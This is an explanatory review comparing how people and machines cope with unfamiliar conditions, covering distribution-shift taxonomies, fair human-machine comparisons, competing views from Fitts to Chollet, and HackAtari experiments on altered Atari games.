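# Do people or machines cope better with unfamiliar conditions? Evidence from games, driving, process control and medicine

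## What counts as a novel condition, and how people and machines are compared

People and machines now share control of many things, including cars, aircraft, chemical plants and video game characters. Many people think machines should handle routine work, because they don't tire, and people should handle the unexpected, because they supposedly improvise better. Many safety arrangements depend on people having this advantage. A pilot monitors an autopilot, and an operator watches a plant that mostly runs itself, because each is the fallback, which takes over when the main controller fails or reaches its limits. A second machine or an automatic safe stop can also be a fallback. If people have no real advantage in unfamiliar conditions, or lose it as machines improve, relying on them as the fallback protects less than it seems to.

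Researchers have compared how people and machines cope with unfamiliar conditions in games, driving, plant control, flying and medical diagnosis. Their results do not fully agree, partly because they define "novel" differently. One team calls a condition novel because a machine never trained on it, another because people find it hard. Some researchers report how well people and machines performed after a change, and others report how much their performance fell.

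### Control tasks and the ways they change

Most of the evidence concerns control tasks, in which an agent, human or machine, acts repeatedly on a changing system and each action affects what the agent faces next. In the textbook example, the cart and pole, an upright pole is hinged to a small cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second to keep the pole from falling. A bad push leaves the pole leaning, and the agent has to correct for the lean with its next push.

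A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers can write one by hand, or a machine can learn one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Mathematically, a policy is a table of probabilities, π(a | s), the chance of taking action a in situation s. A driver's habits are also a policy, though no one can write them out in full. The training distribution is the range of situations a machine met while learning and how often each came up. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones the machine faces now.

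Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what exactly can shift. They treat one step of a control task as a chain: the system is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the system moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

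p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift is a change in at least one of these five factors. In order, they describe where the task starts, how the state appears to the agent, how the agent's hardware and software turn its policy into action, how the system responds, and what counts as success. Obstacles that advance one square per turn under a fixed rule are not a shift, because all five factors stay the same. If the obstacles begin to jump at random, there is a shift, because the system now responds differently.

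All the changes that matter here occur in everyday life. Sometimes only the appearance changes, as when a driver sees a familiar street at night or through a cracked windscreen. Sometimes the dynamics change, so that the same action has a different effect. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cyclist on a rain-slick road, who has to adjust speed and brake more smoothly. Rules or goals can change while the physical world stays the same, as when a French driver has to drive on the left in England, or a taxi passenger with a bad back wants a smooth ride instead of a quick one. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) treats a changed reward, as in the passenger's case, separately from changes in the scene, and points out that the machine may have no way of detecting it. Finally, people can meet a new kind of object or fault, such as the self-checkout till for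 shoppers in the early 2000s, or a warning light that a driver has never seen come on before.

An opponent who looks for weak points is harder to cope with than a condition such as rain, because the opponent seeks out the situations in which a policy does worst, as a tennis player does by sending every ball to a poor backhand. A high average score therefore offers little protection. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 won 99.4% of its competitive games when the public could play it for four days. One human team nevertheless beat it ten times in a row, a streak too unlikely to be luck when the program lost so few games overall.

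How well a system copes with one of these changes is a poor guide to how well it copes with another. In results that Wibowo and colleagues reworked from a 2023 benchmark of learned policies, one policy for a simulated robot hand succeeded in about 90% of attempts in training, 61% after a mild shift of the camera, and none after a change of colours in the scene. It must have depended on colour as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so when conditions change. A second policy had the opposite weakness. It kept 60% under the harshest colour change but only 16% under the harshest camera change. In a driving simulator, a policy that scored about 90 in training scored 98 under mild changes of weather and light, but 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. These were small research systems, well behind current ones, so the numbers don't show what machines can do today.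 They do show why a claim that a system is robust needs to specify the kind of change.

A change in conditions doesn't always make a task harder. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) altered the gravity in the cart-and-pole task over a wide range. A near-optimal controller that still assumed the old value did just as well as before, because the best push was usually the same. A steady sideways force on the cart hurt its performance, since that changes which way to push. A change can also make a task easier. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a locked door that stops needing a key, which shortens the best route. An agent with a fixed policy may still fetch the key, and *NovGrid* (2022) makes the general point that such an agent might never find the simpler solution.

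### Novel to whom?

A novel condition is a situation outside what the person or machine in question has trained on or practised. The last few words carry the weight. Boult and colleagues write the idea as an inequality: a situation w′ is novel to an agent when

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over every w in E

Here E is the record of everything the agent has experienced (whether or not it remembers it), D measures how different two situations are for the task, and δ is a threshold. Because agents with different histories have different E, the same event can be novel to one and familiar to another.

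Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, conclude that no one can compare two agents on the same novelty unless their experience is identical. They therefore define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agents are in them. Most experiments do this in practice by changing the game and then testing every player on the new version. This makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't show how new the change was to the people or to the machines.

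*NovPhy* shows how much prior experience and built-in assumptions can affect a comparison. Gamage and colleagues built variants of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs, and gave them to 47 people and 11 programs. In one variant, the slingshot moved from the left of the screen to the right. People passed 97% of the last tasks in each run, while every program scored zero. People have thrown things in both directions since infancy, so this change was hardly new to the human players. The best programs aimed with a trajectory calculator that came with the game and assumed the normal layout, and learning elsewhere in the program could not correct it. The zero score therefore reflects a fixed component more than a capacity to adapt.

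It is harder to judge what is novel to a person than to a machine, because nobody can look up what a person trained on. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with studies that show people and image-recognition models the same distorted pictures. Such studies usually call a picture "out of distribution" when it departs from the model's training data, but people learn from a lifetime of seeing, not from a finite, controlled training set. A blurred photograph may be new to a model but familiar to anyone who needs glasses, while an infrared image may be familiar to a model but new to a person.

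Xu and colleagues raise three further objections. The settings of one distortion do not translate into those of another, so "level 5 blur" and "level 5 noise" need not be equally severe. Some distortions destroy so much of the picture that comparing people and models on them is meaningless. And a measure of how closely a model's mistakes resemble a person's is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people's mistakes resemble each other.

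Xu and colleagues grade each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. They convert an accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), a scale that spreads out scores near 100%, then subtract the average for clean pictures from the average for distorted ones and divide by the spread among the clean scores. People named about 89% of the clean pictures correctly, which is 2.14 on this scale, with a spread of 0.28. A distortion that cut their accuracy to 75%, or 1.10, would score (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, roughly −3.7. Of 65 distorted conditions, 7 had no statistically significant effect on people, including sketches and pictures turned on their side. Only four people took part in each condition and the threshold for significance was strict, so several of the seven narrowly missed it. Xu and colleagues also excluded conditions so hard that people were guessing. In the remaining conditions, models tend to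 do better than people on clean or nearly clean pictures, but people often do better under heavy blur.

This fixes the comparison of severity. It does less to show whether a condition is novel, because the score measures how hard a picture is for people, and a familiar condition such as thick fog can be hard. A change of colour also counts as trivial on this scale, even where it ruins a machine's performance. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) warns that a human reference point can bias both the design of an experiment and the interpretation of its results.

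The contrast between a machine with a known training set and a person without one is fading. It still holds for specialist systems, which are trained for one task, such as playing a single game or reading one kind of scan, because their makers can list the training data. General-purpose models are trained on broad data and applied to many tasks without retraining. Their training data is so extensive that outsiders can seldom tell whether it included a given puzzle. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, call for private test questions for this reason, since a model's correct answers reveal little if it saw them in training.

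### Score, drop and recovery

Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 in familiar conditions and a person scores 80. The table shows a mild and a severe outcome for the machine after conditions change.

| | Familiar score | Score under novelty | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Machine, mild case | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Machine, severe case | 95 | 70 | 25 |

The performance drop is the familiar score minus the novel one. In the mild case the machine still does the job better, 80 against 76, although the person copes better if judged only by the drop, which is 4 points for the person and 15 for the machine. In the severe case the person does better, 76 against 70. The person does better only when the machine's extra loss exceeds its 15-point lead under familiar conditions. That extra loss is 11 points in the mild case and 21 in the severe one. With the person dropping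 4 points, the two would tie if the machine dropped 19.

Counting errors gives yet another impression of the same results. In the mild case, the machine's errors rise from 5 to 20, while the person's rise from 20 to 24. A report that the machine's errors quadrupled would be accurate, even though the machine still makes fewer than the person.

Both figures are needed. The score under novelty shows whether a person or a machine should be in control when conditions are unfamiliar. The drop shows how far a good record in ordinary conditions can mislead, which matters a great deal when that record is the only evidence available. A small drop is not enough to show good performance, since a policy that always fails shows no drop at all. As Wibowo and colleagues note, preserving a low score is not good generalisation.

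Speed of recovery is a separate measure, which Wibowo and colleagues define as the time from the change until performance has passed its lowest point and returned to a set target. Some machines never recover by themselves, because their policy is frozen and only the maker can retrain it. Others adjust within a session by using what has just happened, even though their internal parameters stay fixed. Recovery matters more the longer the new conditions last. A pilot with a failed instrument gets one attempt, so almost only the first score matters, whereas a factory that permanently changes its raw material can tolerate a bad week.

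*NovPhy* includes a case in which whether people or the program did better depends on how many tasks are counted. In one variant, round wooden objects became magnetic. People passed 69% of the last two of their four novel tasks, and the best program passed 75% of the last twenty of its forty, a lead well within the margins of error. Over its first four tasks, the program was still behind them.

Noticing a change is also different from coping with it. People in that experiment correctly spotted the novelty in 96% of runs, usually on the first changed task. They were worst at spotting a stronger updraught, which is invisible until something flies through it. In the simplest version of that task, players who missed the change adapted as well as those who spotted it.

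### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing the scores of people and machines means little unless several things match, including how much practice each had. The human players in *NovPhy* were novices who saw between one and four normal tasks before each change, while the learning programs had trained on the normal version and then got ten times as many novel tasks as the people did. The machines' advantage in practice makes the human lead more impressive. In many other studies, it is hard to tell which side had the advantage.

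Both sides should also have the same information. Canaan and colleagues report that OpenAI's Dota 2 program received the health and attack strength of every unit in view as a list, while human players have to click on units one at a time to get these details. DeepMind's StarCraft program won its private matches against professionals when it could observe the whole visible map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera around as people do, and it lost the public match. That loss proves little, because it was a single match with an altered program, but comparisons should be checked for such differences in what each side can see.

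People usually do better when given more time, but studies seldom report the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline (a human score used for comparison), and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires reports to state at least the time allowed and the resources available. It adds that poor incentives can lower a human score, just as careless prompting can lower a model's.

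Comparisons should account just as carefully for the tools each side uses. In part of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, the human programmers had access to AI tools, which may have raised the "human" score. For machines, the equivalent is the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can use while it acts. Burnell and colleagues liken a good harness to giving a person a calculator, but they would still test the model and harness together because people will use them together.

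Finally, the comparison depends on which humans are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and would report the percentage of them that a system beats. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, instead recruited 24 specialists and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two specialists attempted each task under the same time and computing limits as the machine, and the best attempt became the score to beat. Comparing machines with average, trained or the best humans is defensible in each case, but the comparisons measure different things, and a "best human" score also rises with the number of people tried. The best models reached "human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules, but what that meant depended on which humans they were compared with.

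Even when all this is in order, a low score may reflect how the test was given. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites psychologists' distinction between performance (what a test records) and competence (what the test-taker can do). Canaan and colleagues go further, arguing that a completely fair contest would need a machine practically identical to a flesh-and-blood human.

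They are probably right, but how much it matters depends on the purpose. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) aims to measure intelligence, so it asks for equal prior knowledge and compares how efficiently each side acquires a skill. By that standard, it is unfair to compare a person with a machine that has played thousands of years' worth of a game. Somebody deciding who should drive a bus has no reason to disable the machine's extra cameras or erase its training. A fair comparison for that decision tests each side under the conditions it would have on the road, including the person's tiredness and phone.

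### Why diagnosis belongs with the rest

Reading a scan is not strictly a control task, because the scan does not change in response to the answer the doctor or program gives. Boult and colleagues fit such cases into their scheme by treating reporting the answer as the action, which makes diagnosis a one-step control task.

Diagnostic studies are still useful because medicine has the same kinds of shift: hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, and new diseases appear. People and machines can judge the same cases, often with a reliable answer to check them against, and researchers can collect thousands of cases, whereas aviation offers only a handful of emergencies. But a diagnosis is a single step, so these studies don't show how mistakes compound. A driver who misjudges a bend enters the next one too fast and off line, and has to recover from a position that practice or training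 may not have covered. Diagnostic studies can therefore show a lot about how well people and machines recognise unfamiliar conditions, but very little about how well they recover once in trouble.

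## Three views of who copes better with the unfamiliar

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before anyone had tested both in the same unfamiliar conditions, so they argued from general ideas about what each could do. The oldest view is that people adapt better, for reasons that will last. A newer view is that people were only ever better at adapting than specialist systems, and that general-purpose models are catching up. Sceptics doubt that people were ever especially good at adapting in the emergencies they are kept on hand to handle.

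### The case for a lasting human advantage

The usual starting point is a list from 1951. A US board planning the future of air traffic control had paid ten psychologists to consider, among other things, which jobs should go to people. Their editor, Paul Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, summed up who did what better at the time:

| People surpassed machines at | Machines surpassed people at |
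|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
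| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts lists improvising among the things people do better because a machine of that period could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, whereas people try many. Fitts also describes how an experienced controller facing an unprecedented emergency draws on similar ones that he or she has seen or only heard about.

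The psychologists had little evidence. They knew of automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely when a disaster overloaded them. Informed people thought that human operators would have got some calls through. Fitts calls it highly doubtful that people generally handle overload better than machines, and warns that nobody could foresee what kinds of machines engineers would build.

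Nehemiah Jordan criticized the list in 1963, arguing that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them item by item is fruitless. Once someone can describe a human task in a machine's terms, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better, and the person is no longer needed. Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier, and called his own list trivial and somewhat misleading. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argued that automating one task changes the work left to the person, which creates new strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to anticipate.

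Designers kept using the list anyway. It is short and gives a definite answer, while advice to make the machine a good "team player" doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular valve. It also describes what engineers already tend to do, which is automate routine work first. But it may not be true of today's machines. No machine in 1951 could reason inductively, and machine learning now consists largely of drawing general patterns from examples. Anyone who argues that the human lead in improvising will last longer than the lead in induction has to explain what people do when they improvise.

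In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. At the skill level, they act without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored procedure, as a cook follows a recipe. When no stored rule fits, they have to move up to the knowledge level, where they work out the goal explicitly, think of possible plans and test them on the real system or on a mental model of how it works.

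People can use the same gauge at all three levels. At the skill level, an operator holding a needle steady treats the reading as a signal, a quantity to keep correcting. At the rule level, the reading is a sign that triggers a procedure, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a mark. At the knowledge level, it is a symbol, a fact about the system that the operator can reason from. Signs don't help with an unfamiliar disturbance, because they only select among rules the operator already has. Rasmussen credits people's success with complex systems largely to their many mental models, from which they can form new rules as needed. In these terms, a machine with only a fixed policy can't go beyond the rule level.

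*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) explains where such models come from. By two months of age, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. They also come to expect people to pursue goals efficiently. Both kinds of knowledge are causal, so people can use them to predict what would happen if something changed. Someone looking at a tower of wooden blocks can judge whether it will fall, and what would happen if the blocks were glued together or made of lead.

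Pattern recognition without a causal model can match people on one such question and fail to answer another. Lake and colleagues cite PhysNet, a network that learned from at least 100,000 simulated scenes to predict whether a tower of two to four cubes would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic pictures, but its designers would have had to retrain it to answer any other question.

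The paper's main example is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A learning program called DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional player did, although it had played for the equivalent of 924 hours and the professional had practised for about two. Later versions reached up to 96%, but only after a great deal of play. One of them was still below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert on video for two minutes, and each then beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of play. This was an informal trial by two people with a stake in the result, but it is believable given how quickly people usually pick up a new video game.

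Lake and colleagues put more weight on people's ability to pursue new goals in a game they already know. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, to beat a friend by only a little, or to touch every ice floe exactly once. The person can use the same model of the game for any of these goals, whereas DQN had a policy for one goal and would have needed retraining for each of the others.

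Under this argument, people keep a lasting advantage only if machines cannot acquire these models through training. Lake and colleagues expected later networks to acquire something similar, and they took no position on whether people are born with the models or learn them.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains why skill can be misleading evidence of adaptability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its makers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Much simplified, for a given level of skill:

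intelligence ≈ average over a range of tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already encountered. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed less experience counts as more intelligent.

Chollet also ranks systems by how widely they can generalise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen within one area of activity, such as driving anywhere. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 Chollet judged that arguably no machine had reached the broad level, and that only humans and possibly other intelligent species had reached the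 extreme one. By the stricter of his two standards, a situation counts as new only if the system's developer hadn't met it either, so a program gets no credit for handling a problem its programmer foresaw. This is close to what the psychologists said in 1951 about built-in flexibility.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that Chollet's definition captures all of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles Chollet built to test the idea may only measure skill at that kind of puzzle. The formula itself does not favour people over machines, and Chollet's judgement that people were far ahead applied to the machines of 2019.

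Some researchers still make much the same distinction. According to Digital Watch's *Study reveals why humans adapt better than AI*, a study led by Bielefeld University found that people generalise through abstraction and concepts, while AI relies on statistics or rules.

### The case that the gap is closing

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper made the opposing argument before general-purpose models existed. The reviewer argued that DQN and the human player were solving different tasks, because DQN began Frostbite knowing nothing while the human had spent years solving similar problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people succeed because they never start from scratch. But if prior experience explains the human lead, a machine with enough experience of the right kind should be able to catch up.

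Madan's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that coping with unfamiliar conditions takes varied experience, and that more data and better network designs are not enough by themselves. Varied examples push a network towards representations that stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the angle of a photograph. They can also keep it from learning shortcuts, since a network cannot rely on green grass to spot cows if its training pictures show cows in many places.

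There may also be no specifically human way of generalising. In *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?*, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) identify three methods that people use: applying simple rules, comparing new things with remembered ones, and applying abstract patterns to new material. Modern AI systems use all three, and often do better than people at a single task. When the paper was written, most systems could handle only one kind of input, such as pictures or text. Models that handled both still did significantly worse than people on tests of logical reasoning, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. If people and machines use the same methods, though, these were differences of degree, and more training could reduce them.

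Training determines the knowledge a model starts a new task with, but how well it then copes depends partly on the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema for games that come without rules or a stated goal. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects. It then writes a computer program for how each action changes them, and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. It plans its moves by running the program, and rewrites it when something unexpected happens in the game. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that "how you use the model matters a lot".

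This is close to what Rasmussen describes at the knowledge level and the model-building that Lake and colleagues found missing from DQN. A general-purpose model that works this way doesn't fit the old contrast between a person who understands the game and a machine that has only memorised good moves.

Memory matters too, because a model that loses track of what happened early in a game can't learn from it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, has a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as Greg Kamradt explains in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

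It is debatable how much of the adapting the machine does. Zeng and colleagues decided in advance that the model should treat each game as a mechanism and write it down as a program, a choice that reflects substantial insight into this kind of game. By Chollet's stricter standard, they deserve some of the credit. They could reply that people also learn general methods from teachers, and that a physicist who was taught to experiment still counts as adaptable.

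It is less clear that the method would work outside games. An ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and the game advances one action at a time. Nobody can write an exact program for a lorry skidding across a motorway, and the driver, human or machine, would not have time to try.

### The case that human adaptability is overrated

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia and lost power in both engines. Captain Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. By his own account, his only training for a water landing had been a classroom discussion decades earlier. Madan asks readers whether they would rather fly with Sullenberger or with a highly skilled artificial general intelligence, if neither had ever landed on water, and prefers Sullenberger. But Madan later asks whether people do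 adapt effortlessly, and notes that several academics, including one of the thesis's supervisors, have doubts.

Sceptics object first to how people count such cases. When a crew saves the aircraft by improvising, people hear about it as a triumph of human adaptability, but when a crew improvises badly or not at all, the case tends to go down as human error. Suppose that crews meet 20 emergencies that no procedure covers, and save the aircraft in 5. Someone who collects rescues would find 5 cases, and someone who collects errors may find 15. Only someone who started with all 20 would know that improvising worked a quarter of the time. Even that success rate wouldn't show whether people or machines cope better, since nobody knows how a machine would have done in the same emergencies.

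The Hudson landing was also less unfamiliar than it sounds, because pilots judge a descent and hold a safe speed on every flight. Rasmussen attributes skilled people's flexibility to their ability to combine practised routines in new ways. They do adapt, but this depends on having the right routines to combine.

Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, asked in 2009 when people should trust an expert's intuition. Despite their opposite reputations, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. In a situation that is new to the expert, the second condition fails. The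 expert can still reason through the problem, but can no longer rely on a practised sense of what is wrong. Feedback is also harder to use when it is delayed. In simulations by Dietrich Dörner and John Sterman, people kept correcting problems that their earlier corrections had already begun to fix.

People also tend to oversimplify what they learn. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort images into two categories. One version depended on a single feature, and the other on two features together. People and rats learned both versions equally well. When they had to sort new images, the rats did about as well on both versions, but people did much worse on the one with two features. In a similar study, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule that clearly didn't fit.

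When the true relationship between two quantities is curved, people often learn a straight line instead. This could matter for braking. On a dry road, a car braking hard needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. A straight line through those two points gives 36 metres at 100 km/h, but the real distance is about 55 metres, because it grows with the square of the speed. A driver who had learned the straight line would judge stopping distances well in town but underestimate them on a motorway. People also find it hard to stop relying on a cue that is no longer relevant, and many changes in conditions require them to do so.

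These laboratory tasks use simple images and numbers, and are very different from an emergency in a cockpit. And a preference for simple rules often helps. Thalmann and Schulz expect people to generalise well from the start when a simple rule about an obvious feature is enough, because a lifetime of experience lets them narrow down the possibilities.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is an example from a real control room. Rasmussen quotes two operators who testified to Congress. One, Frederick, said that the instruments suited the accidents designers had anticipated and could mislead operators in any other. He had taken a high reading to mean too much coolant because he was interpreting it by the emergency procedure. His colleague Faust recalled that the crew kept trying to work out which procedure to follow. Nobody had written one for what was happening,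 so these trained operators needed to work from a model of the plant instead.

Moving to the knowledge level doesn't guarantee success either, because a person can reason carefully from a wrong model of the plant. *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts how James Reason later matched types of error to Rasmussen's levels. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and the rule and knowledge levels each have their own kinds of mistake. Rasmussen thought highly of human flexibility, but in *Ecological Interface Design* he and Vicente advise designers not to force people to think at a higher level than the task requires.

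But Three Mile Island, like the Hudson landing, is flawed evidence of how often people cope, because both events are famous for how they ended.

### Where the views part

More than one of the three views can be partly right. If people improvise badly in emergencies but machines do worse, the sceptics are right about people and the Fitts list is still right about who should be in charge. The disagreement is over five points.

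**Does skill at a task bring adaptability?** Chollet argues that it usually does in people but need not in machines. Those who think the gap is closing agree that a chess program can be skilled without being adaptable, but they consider skill at thousands of varied tasks much better evidence of adaptability. The sceptics doubt that skill carries over very far even in people. Thalmann and Schulz cite studies in which people trained on one memory task improved greatly at it but did no better at a very similar one.

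**Is learning from little experience specific to people?** Lake and colleagues point out that a person can recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once, while the standard set of images for teaching machines to read digits has 6,000 examples of each digit. Whether this shows that people learn from less experience depends largely on whether their earlier years of seeing and drawing shapes count. Someone choosing a person or a machine as a fallback needs to know how many attempts each needs once conditions change, and how much damage the failed attempts do.

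A machine can be safer than people on average and still be more dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose a machine has 2 crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 100 in unusual ones, while people have 5 and 20. If unusual conditions make up 1% of the miles, the machine averages about 3 crashes per million miles and people about 5, even though the machine crashes five times as often as people in unusual conditions. Supporters of broad training expect the machine's crash rate in unusual conditions to fall as models see more kinds of them. Those who believe in a lasting human advantage expect that new kinds will always appear. The sceptics would want to know where the figure of 20 for people came from.

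**Do trained people improvise when they need to?** Some people certainly can, but it is less clear how often an ordinary trained crew does so correctly and in time. Fitts, whose list credits people with improvising, also describes them as notoriously variable under extreme stress, with some performing creditably and others breaking down completely. Training may even discourage improvising if it teaches people to look for the right procedure.

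**Can a person on standby take over?** Someone who has been watching an autopilot for an hour may not know what state the aircraft is in, while someone who has been flying it does. Fitts warned that people are poor monitors and cannot decide sensibly in an emergency unless they know what was happening just before it. The report recommended that machines should generally monitor people. Lisanne Bainbridge later added that, paradoxically, automation takes away the practice a person needs for taking over. So someone could believe everything in the left-hand column of the 1951 list and still think that a person makes a bad fallback.

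### What would count against each view

The case for a lasting human advantage would be much weaker if general-purpose models matched people, after as few attempts, in several kinds of control task that were new to the people, the models and the models' developers. Matching people in one set of games would not be enough, since a harness can be tailored to it. The case would also be weaker if people lost their lead whenever a task contained nothing familiar, because their advantage would then seem to come from experience, which machines can acquire too.

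The view that the gap is closing would be harder to defend if successive models kept improving in familiar conditions but stayed as far behind people as ever in novel ones. It would also be harder to defend if models caught up only on tests that developers had time to study, and fell back each time the test changed. A few strange failures by models would prove little, since people have those too.

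Proving the sceptics wrong would take a count of every outcome, not another famous rescue. Researchers could put many ordinary crews through simulated emergencies that no procedure covered, without telling them what was coming. If most crews worked out what was wrong and recovered, and did so more often than an automatic system in the same emergencies, the sceptics would be wrong about trained people. They would also be wrong about people as a fallback if crews who had spent the previous hour only watching did similarly well.

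## Changed games: programs trained on one version

To test whether a skilled program can adapt, researchers can train it to play a game well, change the game slightly, and see how well it still plays. Old Atari video games suit this test. By 2020, learning programs had beaten human scores on every game in the standard Atari collection, but researchers usually tested a program only on the version of each game it had trained on.

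### Atari games with edited memory

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues built HackAtari, a set of over 200 variants of more than 30 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they changed the console's memory while a game was running. The memory holds everything that changes from moment to moment, such as the height of an enemy on the screen. Someone who finds where that number is stored can stop the enemy from moving by writing the same value there in every frame.

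Most of the variants are meant to be no harder for people than the original games. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars. A variant of Frostbite lines up the ice floes and keeps them still. Variants of Space Invaders shift the shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

Earlier tests had mostly made games harder. If a program's score falls on a harder game, it may have learned the wrong thing, or it may have learned the original game properly and met a task on which people would also do worse. Making the game easier rules out the second explanation. A program that has learned to get a chicken through moving traffic should have no trouble with parked cars. If it fails, its policy must have depended on something other than avoiding cars.

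Pong is a simple form of table tennis, with a paddle at each side of the screen. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. A learning program can therefore win by using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, and Delfosse and colleagues showed in 2024 that programs learn this shortcut. Programs that read medical images can learn shortcuts in a similar way.

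In a variant named LazyEnemy, Blüml and colleagues make the opponent stand still whenever the ball is travelling towards the learning program. They found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and they use it to tell when to overwrite the opponent's height with its previous value. The ball moves as before, so a person who watches it has nothing new to learn, but a program that relies on the opponent's paddle now gets the ball's height wrong.

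The usual way to inspect such programs, highlighting the parts of the screen that most affect their choices, would not have revealed this. In Pong, the highlights fall on the ball and both paddles, as they would for a program that had learned the game properly.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of program on about 30 variants of 17 games. Each program had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, or roughly 900 hours at normal speed, and learned nothing further during the test. For comparison, they recruited 128 people online (the paper also gives the number as 134), aged 18 to 73, and did not select professional gamers. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then had 15 minutes of scored play on it and 15 minutes on one variant.

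| Player | Change in score from original to variant |
|---|---|
| People | Rose on 13 of 15 games, fell slightly on one and clearly on one |
| IMPALA, a program that learns from screen images | Fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games |
| Other programs that learn from screen images | Fell further than IMPALA overall |
| SCoBots, which work from a list of objects | Fell by less than 30% on 9 of 15 games, and by about 20% over the wider set |

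People did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variant, which adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also gives a larger reward for each robbery. They did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had memorised a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. Relying on a memorised route would be a human case of overfitting, although every program that learned from screen images had a larger drop in performance on Ms. Pac-Man than people did.

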